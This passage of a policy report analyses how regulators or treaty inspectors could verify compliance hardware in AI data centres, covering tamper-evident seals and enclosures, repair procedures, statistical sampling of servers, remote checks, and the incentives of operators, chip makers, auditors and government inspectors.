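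Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals were reportedly broken, but argue that it would still be difficult to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. The difficulty depends on how many accelerators each seal protects. Suppose a forger has a 99% chance of opening and restoring a seal without leaving a trace that an inspector would find. If 400 servers have one seal each, the chance of getting into all of them undetected is 0.99 to the power of 400, or just under 2%. If each seal closes a rack of 72 accelerators, the forger needs to open only 45 seals to reach about as many accelerators, and the chance is 64%. With a single seal on the door of the room, it is 99%.

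These figures are optimistic from the verifier's point of view. They assume that inspectors examine every seal and that each forgery succeeds or fails independently, but a method that works on one seal will probably work on the next 399. Using several kinds of seal and changing the designs from year to year would help.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Tamper-responsive enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In a common design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the wall of the enclosure, and a circuit inside monitors the mesh's electrical properties. If cutting or drilling the wall changes those properties, the circuit erases the keys. A battery keeps the circuit running when external power is off. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, four products from two companies had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices.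 Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model had been broken.

The enclosure would not need the battery if the device recreated its key from the mesh's electrical quirks, as with the physically unclonable functions described earlier. A hole in the wall would then change the key. But measuring the mesh can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.

AI accelerators are much harder to enclose than cryptographic processors, mainly because of heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that has to leave through a wall that nobody should be able to get through. Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG proposal considers several arrangements:

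- A small enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well.
- A larger, air-cooled enclosure could draw air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors would check that the foam's shape hadn't changed.
- In a liquid-cooled system, the pipes could pass through the wall, or the liquid could circulate inside and give up its heat to a second circuit at the wall.

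Power and data cables have to pass through the enclosure. Enclosing a whole tray or rack would be quicker to engineer, because the casing wouldn't have to fit closely around one model of chip, but an attacker who got through it would reach many accelerators at once.

Petrie and Aarne don't estimate a price for the enclosure, but they guess that an extra cost of 1% to 2% would be a significant burden on developers in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if a regulation requires the hardware. Servers and networking in the example data centre cost $2.6 billion, so 5% would be $130 million, or about $10,000 per server. A seal costs far less, but somebody has to keep checking it.

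False alarms also do more damage in a tamper-responsive design. A damaged seal leads to an extra inspection, but an enclosure that reacts by mistake erases keys and may destroy the chip. Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* gives this risk as a reason not to protect long-lived, valuable secrets this way, since one false trigger could wipe out millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. If each server enclosure in the example reacted falsely once per 100 years of service, 125 servers would lose their keys every year. If the response also destroyed the accelerators, the operator would lose 1,000 of them a year, worth about $26 million.

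A rival might want to set off the response deliberately. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

### Prototypes and what early versions would lack

Engineers have tested some of the parts. In 2022 Staat and colleagues demonstrated anti-tamper radio on an entire server of the standard 19-inch rack width. Two antennas inside the server measure how radio waves travel between them, and inserting even a needle less than a millimetre thick changes the signal. Technicians could add the antennas to existing machines and reset the system after an authorised repair, which most tamper-responsive designs don't allow. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a programmable surface that changes how the waves reflect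 inside the enclosure, to address several weaknesses in the original. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests they knew of used only metal probes.

At least one company, TamperSec, is developing complete enclosures for AI hardware, and Cankaya and colleagues cite it as an example of the approach. According to a recruitment post by jonathan h, TamperSec's product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. That is a strong claim from a supplier, and a regulator should not rely on it until independent attackers have tried and failed to defeat the product.

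Early FlexHEG devices may have to support simpler rules and accept weaker security, according to Petrie and colleagues. The weaker security would probably mean a "best-effort" tamper-evident enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne recommend as the first step in their development plan. It would be based on existing seals, locks and cameras, and a team could have it ready in one to three years with two to ten person-years of work. Verifiers could discover that an operator had opened an enclosure, but the operator could keep using the accelerators. Even the mature technology might not keep a state out. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, although they can't say how much it would cost per device.

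They give tamper resistance a lower priority partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their AI models from theft. One sign of demand is that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for keeping out the most capable state hackers, calls for tamper protection around the parts of an accelerator where data is unencrypted. According to the draft, the security designs of today's commercial accelerators don't cover physical attacks. However, a company that buys an enclosure to keep thieves out will expect to open it whenever it likes, while the verifier needs one that the company can't open unnoticed.

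### How often technicians would break the seals

A sealed fuel container can stay closed for years, but AI servers break down. The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 language models. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faults in GPU memory another 72 times, or about once every six hours in total. If every one of those faults meant replacing an accelerator, the yearly rate would be:

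(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

At that rate, technicians in the example data centre would open about 25 servers a day. The figure is rough and describes hardware that was new in 2024. A restart clears some faults, so the number of replacements could be much lower. But the calculation leaves out fans, network cards, power supplies and loose cables, which are also reasons to open a server.

The effect on the seals depends on how much equipment each one encloses. If the faults are independent, the figures for the example site are:

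| Each seal encloses | Seals needed | Openings per seal per year | Chance of staying closed for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 100,000 | 0.09 | 96% |
| A server of 8 | 12,500 | 0.7 | 70% |
| A rack of 72 | About 1,400 | 6.5 | 4% |
| The whole building | 1 | About 9,000 | Practically none |

With one seal per server, technicians would legitimately replace the seals on about 3,800 servers between the March and September inspections. An operator that wanted to tamper with 400 servers could report invented faults in them and hide the work among the real repairs. This would raise the number of openings by only about 9%, which the verifier might not notice because the rate of real faults varies with the age of the hardware and the quality of the cooling.

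If each accelerator had its own seal, nearly all the seals would stay intact between inspections, but this would take 100,000 seals and the most difficult cooling design. Rack seals are easier to manage but would almost never last from one inspection to the next. Engineers could make it necessary to open the enclosure less often by leaving fans and power supplies outside it, as long as technicians replacing those parts can't reach the module or its connections.

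### Repairing a server without losing track of it

Petrie and Aarne say the enclosure project should include rules for maintenance, so that nobody can use a repair to disguise tampering. They don't spell out the rules. A workable procedure would probably look something like this:

1. The operator reports the fault, and the verifier compares the report with the server's power readings and heartbeats.
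2. Someone checks the old seal before anyone breaks it. Otherwise the repair would destroy the evidence of earlier tampering.
3. The technician records the serial number of every part that goes in or comes out. A faulty accelerator stays on the register until a witness sees its destruction.
4. After the repair, the module answers a fresh challenge, and the server runs a short known workload to show that the module still measures correctly.
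5. Someone fits a new seal and enters its number in the register.

The procedure is only as good as the person who carries it out, and the operator's own technician could falsify most of the steps. There are five main ways around this problem. The costs below assume 25 repairs a day, an hour per repair and $26,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server and network:

| Method | Rough cost at the example site | Main weakness |
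|---|---|---|
| An inspector watches each repair | About six full-time inspectors | Outsiders spend every day among the operator's secrets |
| Approved technicians do the repairs | Training and licences | The operator may bribe or pressure them |
| Cameras record each repair | 25 hours of recordings a day | A technician's hands or body can hide the work |
| Technicians swap in sealed spare servers | About 350 spares, worth $73 million, if repairs take two weeks | Servers are constantly moving in and out of the building |
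| Failed accelerators stay where they are | About $240 million of lost hardware in the first year | Losses grow every year |

Six inspectors are affordable for one large data centre. The world's frontier AI chips could fill roughly 200 such sites, which would need about 1,100 inspectors in total, four times as many as the IAEA regularly deploys. An inspector could save time by coming once a week and watching all the repairs in one visit. About 90 broken servers, less than 1% of the site's servers, would then be waiting for repair on an average day.

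Approved technicians are the cheapest option, and European tachographs already depend on approved workshops. Careless operators would have little reason to corrupt the technicians, but a company that cheats for profit might. The technicians therefore shouldn't owe their jobs to the company whose servers they repair, and inspectors should sometimes reopen a server that a technician has just closed. A local technician's licence would provide very little assurance in a country whose government is the suspected violator.

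Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two people to be present in the most sensitive parts of a data centre, and would let only people with the highest clearance enter unescorted. The two-person rule could be useful for repairs, but it protects the company from a dishonest employee. If the company itself is cheating, both employees may be following its instructions, so the verifier would have to choose one of the pair. That person would need either the highest clearance or an escort.

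Electronic seals make camera recordings easier to review, because the seal's log shows which minutes to watch. Most data centres already have cameras, but the operator controls those recordings, so the verifier would need its own. The operator would want to limit what the verifier's cameras could see, and might agree to one that points only at a repair bench.

With sealed spares, technicians don't have to open servers in the data centre. A technician unplugs the whole broken server and connects another that the verifier has already checked and sealed. The broken server stays sealed until it reaches a workshop, where inspectors can properly supervise many repairs in one place. The verifier still has to check the new server's cables and power feeds, and to track about 25 servers a day in each direction, any of which could go missing on the way.

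Leaving failed units in place is the most secure choice, because nobody has an excuse to open anything. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing more accelerators than necessary so that the system can tolerate some failures. They expect this to be easier in racks like Nvidia's NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid-like networks, where one failed chip makes data harder to route. At the Llama 3 failure rate, 9% of the accelerators would have failed after one year and about 30% after four. If one failed accelerator put its whole server out of use, half the servers would be idle within a year.

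For a company under ordinary regulation, sealed spares with cameras in the workshop look like the best compromise. The 350 spare servers are less than 3% of the fleet, and the operator would keep some spares anyway. A treaty between rivals could use the same arrangement, with inspectors from both sides in the workshop and an inspector present at each exchange. If the 9% rate proves too high because most faults clear after a restart, the arrangement would need proportionally fewer spares and inspectors.

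## How many systems must be inspected

Heartbeats and repair records are more convincing if inspectors sometimes open a server to check them. A full inspection might mean reading the label, sending the module a challenge from trusted equipment attached to it, tracing the cables, checking the seal and running a short known workload. If this takes one inspector two hours, inspecting all 12,500 servers in the example data centre would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 16 inspectors.

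Inspecting a random sample takes much less time than inspecting every server, if a serious violation would involve many servers. In this section, a server is "bad" if its module is missing, counterfeit, misplaced or switched off.

### The chance of finding at least one bad server

If *D* of a site's *N* servers are bad and inspectors open *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad server is:

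P = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* servers out of *N*, and C(*N* − *D*, *n*) is the number of those choices that include none of the *D* bad servers. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the inspectors miss every bad server. With 10 servers, two of them bad, and three inspections, there are 120 possible samples, and 56 of them contain only good servers. The inspectors therefore have a 47% chance of missing both bad servers and a 53% chance of finding at least one.

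For a 95% chance in the example data centre, the numbers are:

| Bad servers | Accelerators in them | Servers to inspect | Inspector-hours | Working days for ten inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3,200 | 92 | 184 | 2 |
| 125 | 1,000 | 295 | 590 | 7 |
| 50 | 400 | 726 | 1,452 | 18 |
| 10 | 80 | 3,235 | 6,470 | 81 |
| 1 | 8 | 11,875 | 23,750 | 297 |

Unless there are very few bad servers, the required sample is roughly 3*N*/*D*, where *N* is the total number of servers and *D* is the number of bad ones. Halving the number of bad servers therefore roughly doubles the number that must be inspected.

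A clean sample of 295 means that inspectors would probably have found a bad server if the site had 125 of them. It doesn't mean that the site is 95% likely to be compliant. If the site had only ten bad servers, a sample of that size would miss all of them almost four times out of five.

Finding a bad server doesn't prove cheating either. If 48 modules at the site have ordinary faults, as in the earlier example, a sample of 295 will include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. A module that has been reporting normally but turns out not to be working is more worrying. Inspectors can also use the sample to estimate the total number of bad servers, much as IAEA inspectors extrapolate from a random sample of items to a whole group (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). Three bad servers among 295 would suggest about 125 at the site, though the true number could easily be anywhere from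 25 to 370.

### How large a violation has to be to matter

Which row of the table applies depends on how many accelerators a serious violation needs, which the table doesn't show. If it needs 1,000, the operator has to tamper with at least 125 servers, and ten inspectors can finish the sample in a week and a half. If 80 are enough, the same team needs four months, and it might be simpler to inspect every server.

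For nuclear material, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, from Belgium's nuclear research centre, a sampling plan is designed to detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a group of items with a required probability.

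Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing a kilogram of plutonium. If a thief takes 8 kilograms by emptying eight cans, inspectors must check 62 cans to have a 95% chance of finding an empty one. If the thief instead takes a tenth of the plutonium from each of 80 cans, inspectors need to check only six to have the same chance of selecting a tampered one, but their instruments must be accurate enough to detect that a tenth is missing. A thief can therefore reduce the chance that inspectors select a bad item by making it easier to recognise, or reduce the chance that they recognise it by making it more likely to be selected.

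A data-centre operator could similarly bypass the modules in ten servers all the time or in 125 servers for 8% of the time, and get the same amount of unsupervised computing. In the second case, a sample of 295 servers will almost certainly include at least one of the 125, but its module will probably be working when the inspector arrives. Unless the bypass has left a trace, such as a broken seal or an unexplained restart, the chance of detection is about 21% in both cases.

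AI has no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity, but one could be derived from a limit on the computing used in a training run. At the peak speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 3,200 accelerators for a year. These fill 400 servers, so inspectors would need to sample 92 servers. The sample rises to about 900 if the limit is 10²⁵ operations, and to about 6,600, more than half the servers at the site, if it is 10²⁴.

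*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a version of this approach for individual chips. Firmware on each chip would record a fingerprint of the AI model held in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips and check that each fingerprint matched training that the operator had declared. To detect a forbidden run, they would need to find only one chip with an incriminating log.

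Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For an operator with 100,000 H100s:

| Operations in the training run | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, from 2020) | About 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, from 2022) | About 3,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | About 770 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | About 60 |

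These numbers apply to an operator that reaches at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint recorded before the operator passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. A verifier that wants to catch smaller violations can set its own threshold at half the legal one and inspect more chips. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the operator, since it also gives inspectors more chances to select each chip. This depends on the fingerprints, which stop an operator from hiding past work by restoring a chip before the visit. The H100 has no sealed log for storing them.

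Several operators could also share a forbidden run, so that none contributes many chips. To catch this, Shavit proposes sampling the whole world's chips as though one operator owned them. If 125 bad servers were hidden among 2.5 million, the verifier would have to inspect about 59,200, almost the same total as 295 at each of 200 sites. At two hours per server, inspecting that many once a year would occupy about 74 full-time inspectors. If only ten servers were bad, the work would require more than 800 inspectors.

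Shavit estimates that catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the IAEA has. Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and at least 1,000 inspections per inspector per year. The world had about two-thirds of that computing power in March 2026, so the estimate is still useful, but it will soon be too low if computing power keeps growing quickly.

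The sample of servers inspected must also grow if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability could fall. Koopmanschap and Barten expect supervision of known sites to still work in that case, because the regime monitors every chip individually, although enforcement would cost more as more actors became able to break the rules. That holds for checks that cover every chip, but checks that open only a sample of servers become less likely to catch a violation as the number of chips it involves falls, unless the number of inspections rises in proportion.

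Published estimates for export controls are much lower. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* suggested that 5,000 inspections a year could give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit sites with more chips more often. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each.

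Grunewald's figure is so low because each inspection covers a whole site. The auditor counts the servers and opens a few. One count covers thousands of machines and shows whether any are missing, which is what an export regulator most wants to know. It doesn't show whether the modules in the remaining servers are switched on, so verifying that compliance hardware is running requires the larger samples.

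### Five assumptions behind the formula

The formula gives the right answer only if the register is complete, inspectors choose servers at random, nobody changes the servers after they are chosen, the inspection would reveal a fault, and every server is accessible. An operator that wants to cheat will probably try to violate these assumptions before it tries to fool a thorough inspector.

A sample is reliable only if the register is complete. For example, inspectors can't select 400 servers in a rented building if the register doesn't list them. They can reduce this problem by choosing serial numbers from the manufacturer's delivery records and asking the operator to produce those machines. Shavit points out that a matching serial number also confirms that the operator hasn't secretly resold the chip.

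The verifier must choose the 295 servers at random. If the operator chooses them, or steers the inspectors towards certain rows, the result is worthless. In the dummy-server case, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and ordered audits. But prosecutors allege that one defendant worked with the buyer's executives to manage access during the audits, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

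The operator may also worry, legitimately, that inspectors could pretend to choose servers at random but always open the ones with the most interesting secrets. To prevent this, both sides can generate the random choice jointly, as they would the random numbers in the Secure Gateway Device.

*The operator can't alter servers after the inspectors choose which to check.* Suppose a technician can restore a bypassed module in an hour. Twenty technicians could restore all 125 in one working day, so a day's notice of a visit would be enough to hide the bypasses, even if the operator didn't know which servers the inspectors would choose.

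The obvious remedy is to inspect at short notice. The IAEA does this at random in some countries, but according to its glossary, whether conditions allow such inspections varies by country. Shavit cites the START arms control treaties as a precedent, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles. Data centres run day and night, so inspectors have less reason than at many factories to wait until the right staff are present.

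Even a surprise visit gives the operator time to react, because 295 inspections take ten inspectors more than a week. If technicians can quietly repair every bad server on the first night, only the first day's 40 inspections count, and the chance of finding at least one of 125 bad servers falls from 95% to about 33%. Inspectors should reveal the chosen servers a few at a time, but that doesn't help if the operator repairs every bad server.

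Inspectors also need to freeze the site. On arrival, they could collect a signed restart count from every module, put temporary seals on the rack doors and forbid anyone to move equipment until they finish. An inspector would have to be present for urgent repairs. A week-long freeze would inconvenience the operator, whose technicians would normally open about 25 servers a day, so a larger inspection team and a shorter visit may suit both sides.

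The verifier could also spread the work over the year. If it inspected 50 servers in a surprise visit each month, it would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one of 125 bad servers on each visit, and a 95% chance after six visits. The six visits would take 300 inspections in total, about as many as one large visit, but each would take ten inspectors little more than a day. The operator would also never know that it was safe from inspection. A violation that lasted only one month would have a 61% chance of escaping detection, which might be too high for a treaty but would probably deter most companies if the penalty were large.

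The required sample size depends on how often inspectors recognise a bad server when they open it. If they recognise only 80% of them, a sample of 295 gives a 91% chance of finding at least one, and at 50% the chance falls to 77%. A larger sample can make up for this when there are many bad servers. It can't help if the operator has found a method that inspectors never recognise, even if they inspect 12,500 servers.

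Verifiers can measure how often inspectors detect tampering by having a separate team tamper with a few servers, with the operator's consent, and counting how many the inspectors find. They can also combine quick and thorough checks, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* calls this multiple method sampling. If reading the label and requesting a signed reply takes ten minutes, inspectors could check 3,235 servers in about 540 hours, compared with 590 hours for full inspections of 295 servers. If ten modules were missing, the quick checks would probably find at least one. A module that measures nothing but has a valid key would pass the quick check, so some servers still need the full two-hour inspection.

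*No area is off limits.* An operator may bar inspectors from a hall of 1,000 servers, saying that it does secret work for the military. If all 125 bad servers are in that hall, no sample from the other 11,500 will find them. Some objections to access will be legitimate. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that on-site inspections are intrusive and raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

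In this case, the verifier should treat the hall as a separate stratum with its own sample. Because 125 bad servers would make up an eighth of the hall, inspectors would need to examine only 23 servers there, plus 271 in the rest of the building. The total of 294 is about the same as before, and the chance of finding at least one bad server is at least 95% if they are all inside the hall or all outside it.

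The operator could bring those 23 servers out for inspection. Shavit suggests removing the storage drives and taking selected machines to a neutral site, which some operators may prefer to letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. The verifier would have to choose the machines and seal them immediately, because the operator could otherwise repair them on the way. Moving them also destroys the evidence of how they were connected, so someone would still have to check the cables in the hall. If the operator refuses all of this, the verifier can't use results from other halls to fill the gap and has to report 8,000 accelerators as unverified.

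### Why a gateway has to be checked every time

Inspectors can check a sample of servers because a serious violation needs many bad ones. Sampling works poorly for the network gateways at the edge of the building, because a single bad gateway can defeat the whole system. To have a 95% chance of finding one bad gateway among the 25 in the example data centre, inspectors would have to check 24, so they might as well check all 25.

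Inspecting 25 gateways would take 200 hours even at a full working day each, about a third of the time for the server sample. The larger burden is searching for cables that leave the building some other way. Inspectors can't sample undeclared cables because they aren't on any list, so they have to search the whole boundary of the building on every visit and use cameras and seals to watch it between visits.

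Once all the traffic passes through a gateway, sampling becomes useful again, because the verifier can check a few of the hashed records against the original data. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. The operator can't repair a false record after the verifier has chosen it, because the verifier already holds the hash.

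A flaw in a module's design is easier to deal with because every module of that design has it, so inspectors can take any one to a laboratory and examine it for as long as they like. If only some of the modules are counterfeit, the usual formula applies. If 10% of the modules at the example site were counterfeit, dismantling 29 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one counterfeit.

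### On-site visits and video

Auditors can do some inspections remotely through a directed video walkthrough, telling someone at the site on a live call where to walk, which rack to open and what to show the camera. If each server took 20 minutes, a sample of 295 would take about 98 hours of the auditor's time, a sixth of the time for full inspections on site. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers remote video less demanding than physical inspection but easier to stage or manipulate, for instance with AI-generated footage.

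The main weakness is that the operator holds the camera. The auditor sees one part of the room at a time and can't be certain which building the room is in. While the technician walks slowly down a corridor, colleagues could move a working server into the next rack. A camera that signs its recordings would prevent later editing, but it would still sign a recording of a screen. The auditor also can't attach trusted equipment to the module, so replies that seem to come from the module might come from somewhere else.

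Unexpected instructions make staging harder. The auditor could choose a server during the call, ask the technician to unplug its network cable and check that its heartbeats stop at that moment. An operator with a dummy in the rack would have to disconnect the real server elsewhere at the same time. The module could also have a small light that flashes a pattern based on a fresh challenge. A skilled team could probably relay the pattern to a light on a dummy, so these tests make cheating harder without ruling it out. They also add to the 20 minutes.

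An on-site visit is better than video only if the inspector does something that can't be done by video. Auditors who just walk around a warehouse, look at boxes and read stickers could get almost the same evidence from a good camera. The U.S. Department of Justice says that surveillance cameras recorded the two men preparing the dummy servers. That footage revealed more than a guided tour would have, because the cameras were recording before the inspection began.

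Avellar considers on-site inspection too expensive for routine use and would reserve it for high-risk exports. Grunewald treats random on-site inspection as the basic gold standard but leaves auditors free to develop cheaper methods. For chip modules, Grunewald's position seems safer, because the random sample is the part of the system that has to work against a skilled cheat. If an operator with a good record has a minor discrepancy, such as a server that seems to have moved to the next rack, video would be a reasonable way to follow up.

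Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical inspections can often substitute for verification methods that are still being developed. If early modules are easy to defeat, a verifier could start with many inspections and carry out fewer as the modules improve.

### Using remote checks to direct the visits

Remote checks cost little per server, so the verifier can run them on all 12,500 and send inspectors to any that look wrong. Avellar suggests a similar order for exported chips, with cheap remote checks first and a video call or visit if they show an anomaly. The IAEA's glossary also lists reduced inspection effort as a benefit of sending data from its equipment to headquarters.

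Suppose the remote checks would expose a group of 125 bad servers 80% of the time, and that remote checks and random visits fail independently. The random visits then need to find only three-quarters of the groups that the remote checks miss, which leaves a 5% chance (20% × 25%) of missing a group. That reduces the random sample from 295 servers to 138 and saves more than 300 inspector-hours, though some of those hours would go to visiting suspicious servers.

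Some visits must remain random, as with roadside checks on tachographs. Random visits show the verifier how often the remote checks miss a bad server, which it needs to know before relying on the 80%.

The calculation fails if both checks depend on the same secret. A remote check treats a module as genuine and accepts its reply because the module has a certificate signed by its maker. If an on-site inspector plugs in trusted equipment but relies on the same certificate, the visit confirms that the reply came from that server, but not that the maker issued the certificate. Someone who had stolen the maker's signing key could certify 12,500 counterfeit boards, and every one would pass both checks.

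If there is a 5% chance that this has happened, the chance of missing a violation is at least 5%, even if inspectors visit every server. With the smaller sample of 138, it is nearly 10%, about twice what the verifier thinks. A maker that helped the operator would cause the same problem without any theft. Shavit raises a version of this in which the chipmaker and the operator agree on firmware with a hidden way to turn the logging off.

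Visits should therefore include at least one test that doesn't depend on the maker's keys. An inspector could run a known workload and compare the module's report with a reading from the inspector's own power meter. The verifier could also send a few boards to a laboratory to be compared with the approved design, although this would miss a backdoor that the maker had included in the design itself. When a module is commissioned, the verifier could add a second certificate signed with its own key, so that a thief would need to steal keys from two organisations.

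These precautions also help after a theft is discovered. Under IAEA rules, the agency can't authenticate information from equipment with a compromised security-critical component, or use that equipment for independent measurements. If a verifier learned in September that someone had stolen the maker's key in April, five months of signed reports from every module with that maker's certificate would be in doubt. Inspectors could still use their own power readings and laboratory results from those months.

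## Who does the checking and why both sides would believe it

An inspector's power readings are useful partly because the operator's own staff didn't take them. Every other check also depends partly on who carries it out. There are four main candidates:

| Checker | Access | Incentives | Cost | Who can check its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every server, cable and record | Wants to pass, and may be the cheat | Lowest, since its staff are already there | A regulator with the power to enter |
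| Chip maker | Designs, signing keys, delivery records and remote replies from chips, but rarely the building | Wants to avoid penalties without losing customers | Low per chip once the software exists | Independent laboratories, if the maker shares its designs |
| Accredited private auditor | Whatever its contract and the host country allow | Wants to keep both its accreditation and its clients | About $2.50 per chip per year to check presence, more to test modules | The government that accredits it |
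| Government or treaty inspector | Whatever the law or treaty allows | Wants to find violations, and perhaps to learn secrets | Salaries, training and travel at public expense | Courts, government watchdogs or other treaty members |

### Self-certification and truck logging devices

Self-reporting is already normal in AI regulation. Ansari found that rules and voluntary schemes in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies to report how much computing they used in training. None had an independent technical way to check those reports.

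In American trucking, the makers of monitoring equipment certify it themselves. Since 2017 most interstate truck drivers have had to use an electronic logging device, which records their hours much as a tachograph does in Europe. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) publishes a detailed specification, but the makers test their own devices, then register on the agency's website and certify that each model and version meets the specification.

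In February 2026 the agency's approved list had 992 devices and its revoked list had 332, according to Land Line's *ELD crack down continues as feds revoke nine devices*. So a quarter of the devices on the two lists had lost their approval. The agency had revoked only 88, and the other 244 were "self-revoked". Some of those makers may just have stopped selling the product, so not all 244 are necessarily failures.

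On 12 November 2026, the agency removed another 121 devices in one day, more than it had revoked in the eight years to February. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports that the agency had already removed 60 that year, and that it reinstated one of the 121 within a week. The total for 2025 was 38, more than 80% higher than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026). The agency probably started looking harder, since the devices are unlikely to have become nearly five times worse in a year. If so, many faulty devices may have been in use for years.

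The makers' incentives help to explain this. A trucking company chooses and pays for the device that monitors its drivers, so a maker can attract customers by making the records easy to change. CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* mentions vendors who called trucking companies and offered to help them cheat. Gallagher's *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026) reports that in 2024 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, warned the agency to tighten its rules to prevent fake logs.

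Revoking a device doesn't always remove the fault, because devices with different brand names often run the same software, as Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) points out. In March 2026 the FMCSA revoked 14 devices, at least eight of which came from one provider under different names.

In December 2025 the agency announced a stricter application process. According to CCJ, agency staff now verify the maker's contact details, the technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of active, inactive and revoked devices. This should make it harder for a banned maker to return under a new name, but these checks don't show whether the device works. *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that the agency did not require independent certification,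 although Canada already does. In November 2026 the agency was still preparing a proposal for new rules, and it may yet abolish self-certification.

An AI regulator could avoid much of this by having an independent laboratory test each model of module before anyone can sell it. It would also need a plan for revoking its approval of a model that is already in thousands of servers. Trucking companies get 60 days to replace a revoked device, and their drivers keep paper logs in the meantime. A data centre has no equivalent of a paper log, and in 60 days the 100,000 accelerators in the example could complete five training runs of 10²⁶ operations at peak speed. Until the modules were replaced, the regulator would have to rely on its own power meters and more frequent visits.

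### What the chip maker can contribute

The chip maker can check far more machines than any inspector, because it can request signed reports from them remotely. It also knows which chips it made and who bought them. Nvidia is developing software that lets data-centre operators monitor the health and inventory of all their GPUs, according to TRT World, but customers decide whether to install it.

Those customers are also the maker's income, so a maker that reports them to a regulator may lose sales to one that doesn't. Commercial interests also conflict with security in the chip's design. Baker and colleagues point out that when the same chip does the work and verifies it, better security may mean delaying the whole product or changing its supply chain. Without a major effort, they expect on-chip mechanisms to have design flaws that nobody can repair in existing chips, so millions of chips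 might need replacing. They therefore see a case for separate verification hardware, which its makers can design for security alone.

A regulator should use the maker's delivery records and keys. But it would be unwise to let the maker also decide whether its best customers are following the rules, because it profits from selling to them.

### Private auditors and government inspectors

Government inspectors have fewer commercial conflicts, but there aren't many inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS carries out about 1,500 checks a year on how buyers use controlled goods of every kind. Grunewald recommends 70 inspections a month per million chips. At that rate, 1,500 checks a year would cover fewer than two million AI chips,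 even if BIS inspected nothing else.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, therefore proposes a market of accredited export auditors. BIS would require importers of certain goods to hire one, either as a condition of an export licence or in return for a licence exemption. Accounting firms, industrial inspection companies, manufacturers and new specialist firms could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that didn't carry it out. Auditors would report suspected violations to BIS, which would remain responsible for enforcement.

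At the estimated $2.50 per chip per year, auditing the example data centre would cost roughly $250,000 a year, or about 0.01% of the price of its servers and networking. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. According to Avellar, no such accreditation system existed as of July 2026.

The importer would hire the auditor, so an importer with something to hide would look for an undemanding firm, and auditors who compete on price might also compete on leniency. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the dummy-server case suggests that this concern is plausible. Accreditation helps only if BIS notices poor work, and an auditor could faithfully carry out a plan too weak to find anything. Allowing manufacturers to act as auditors could also bring back the chip maker's conflict of interest.

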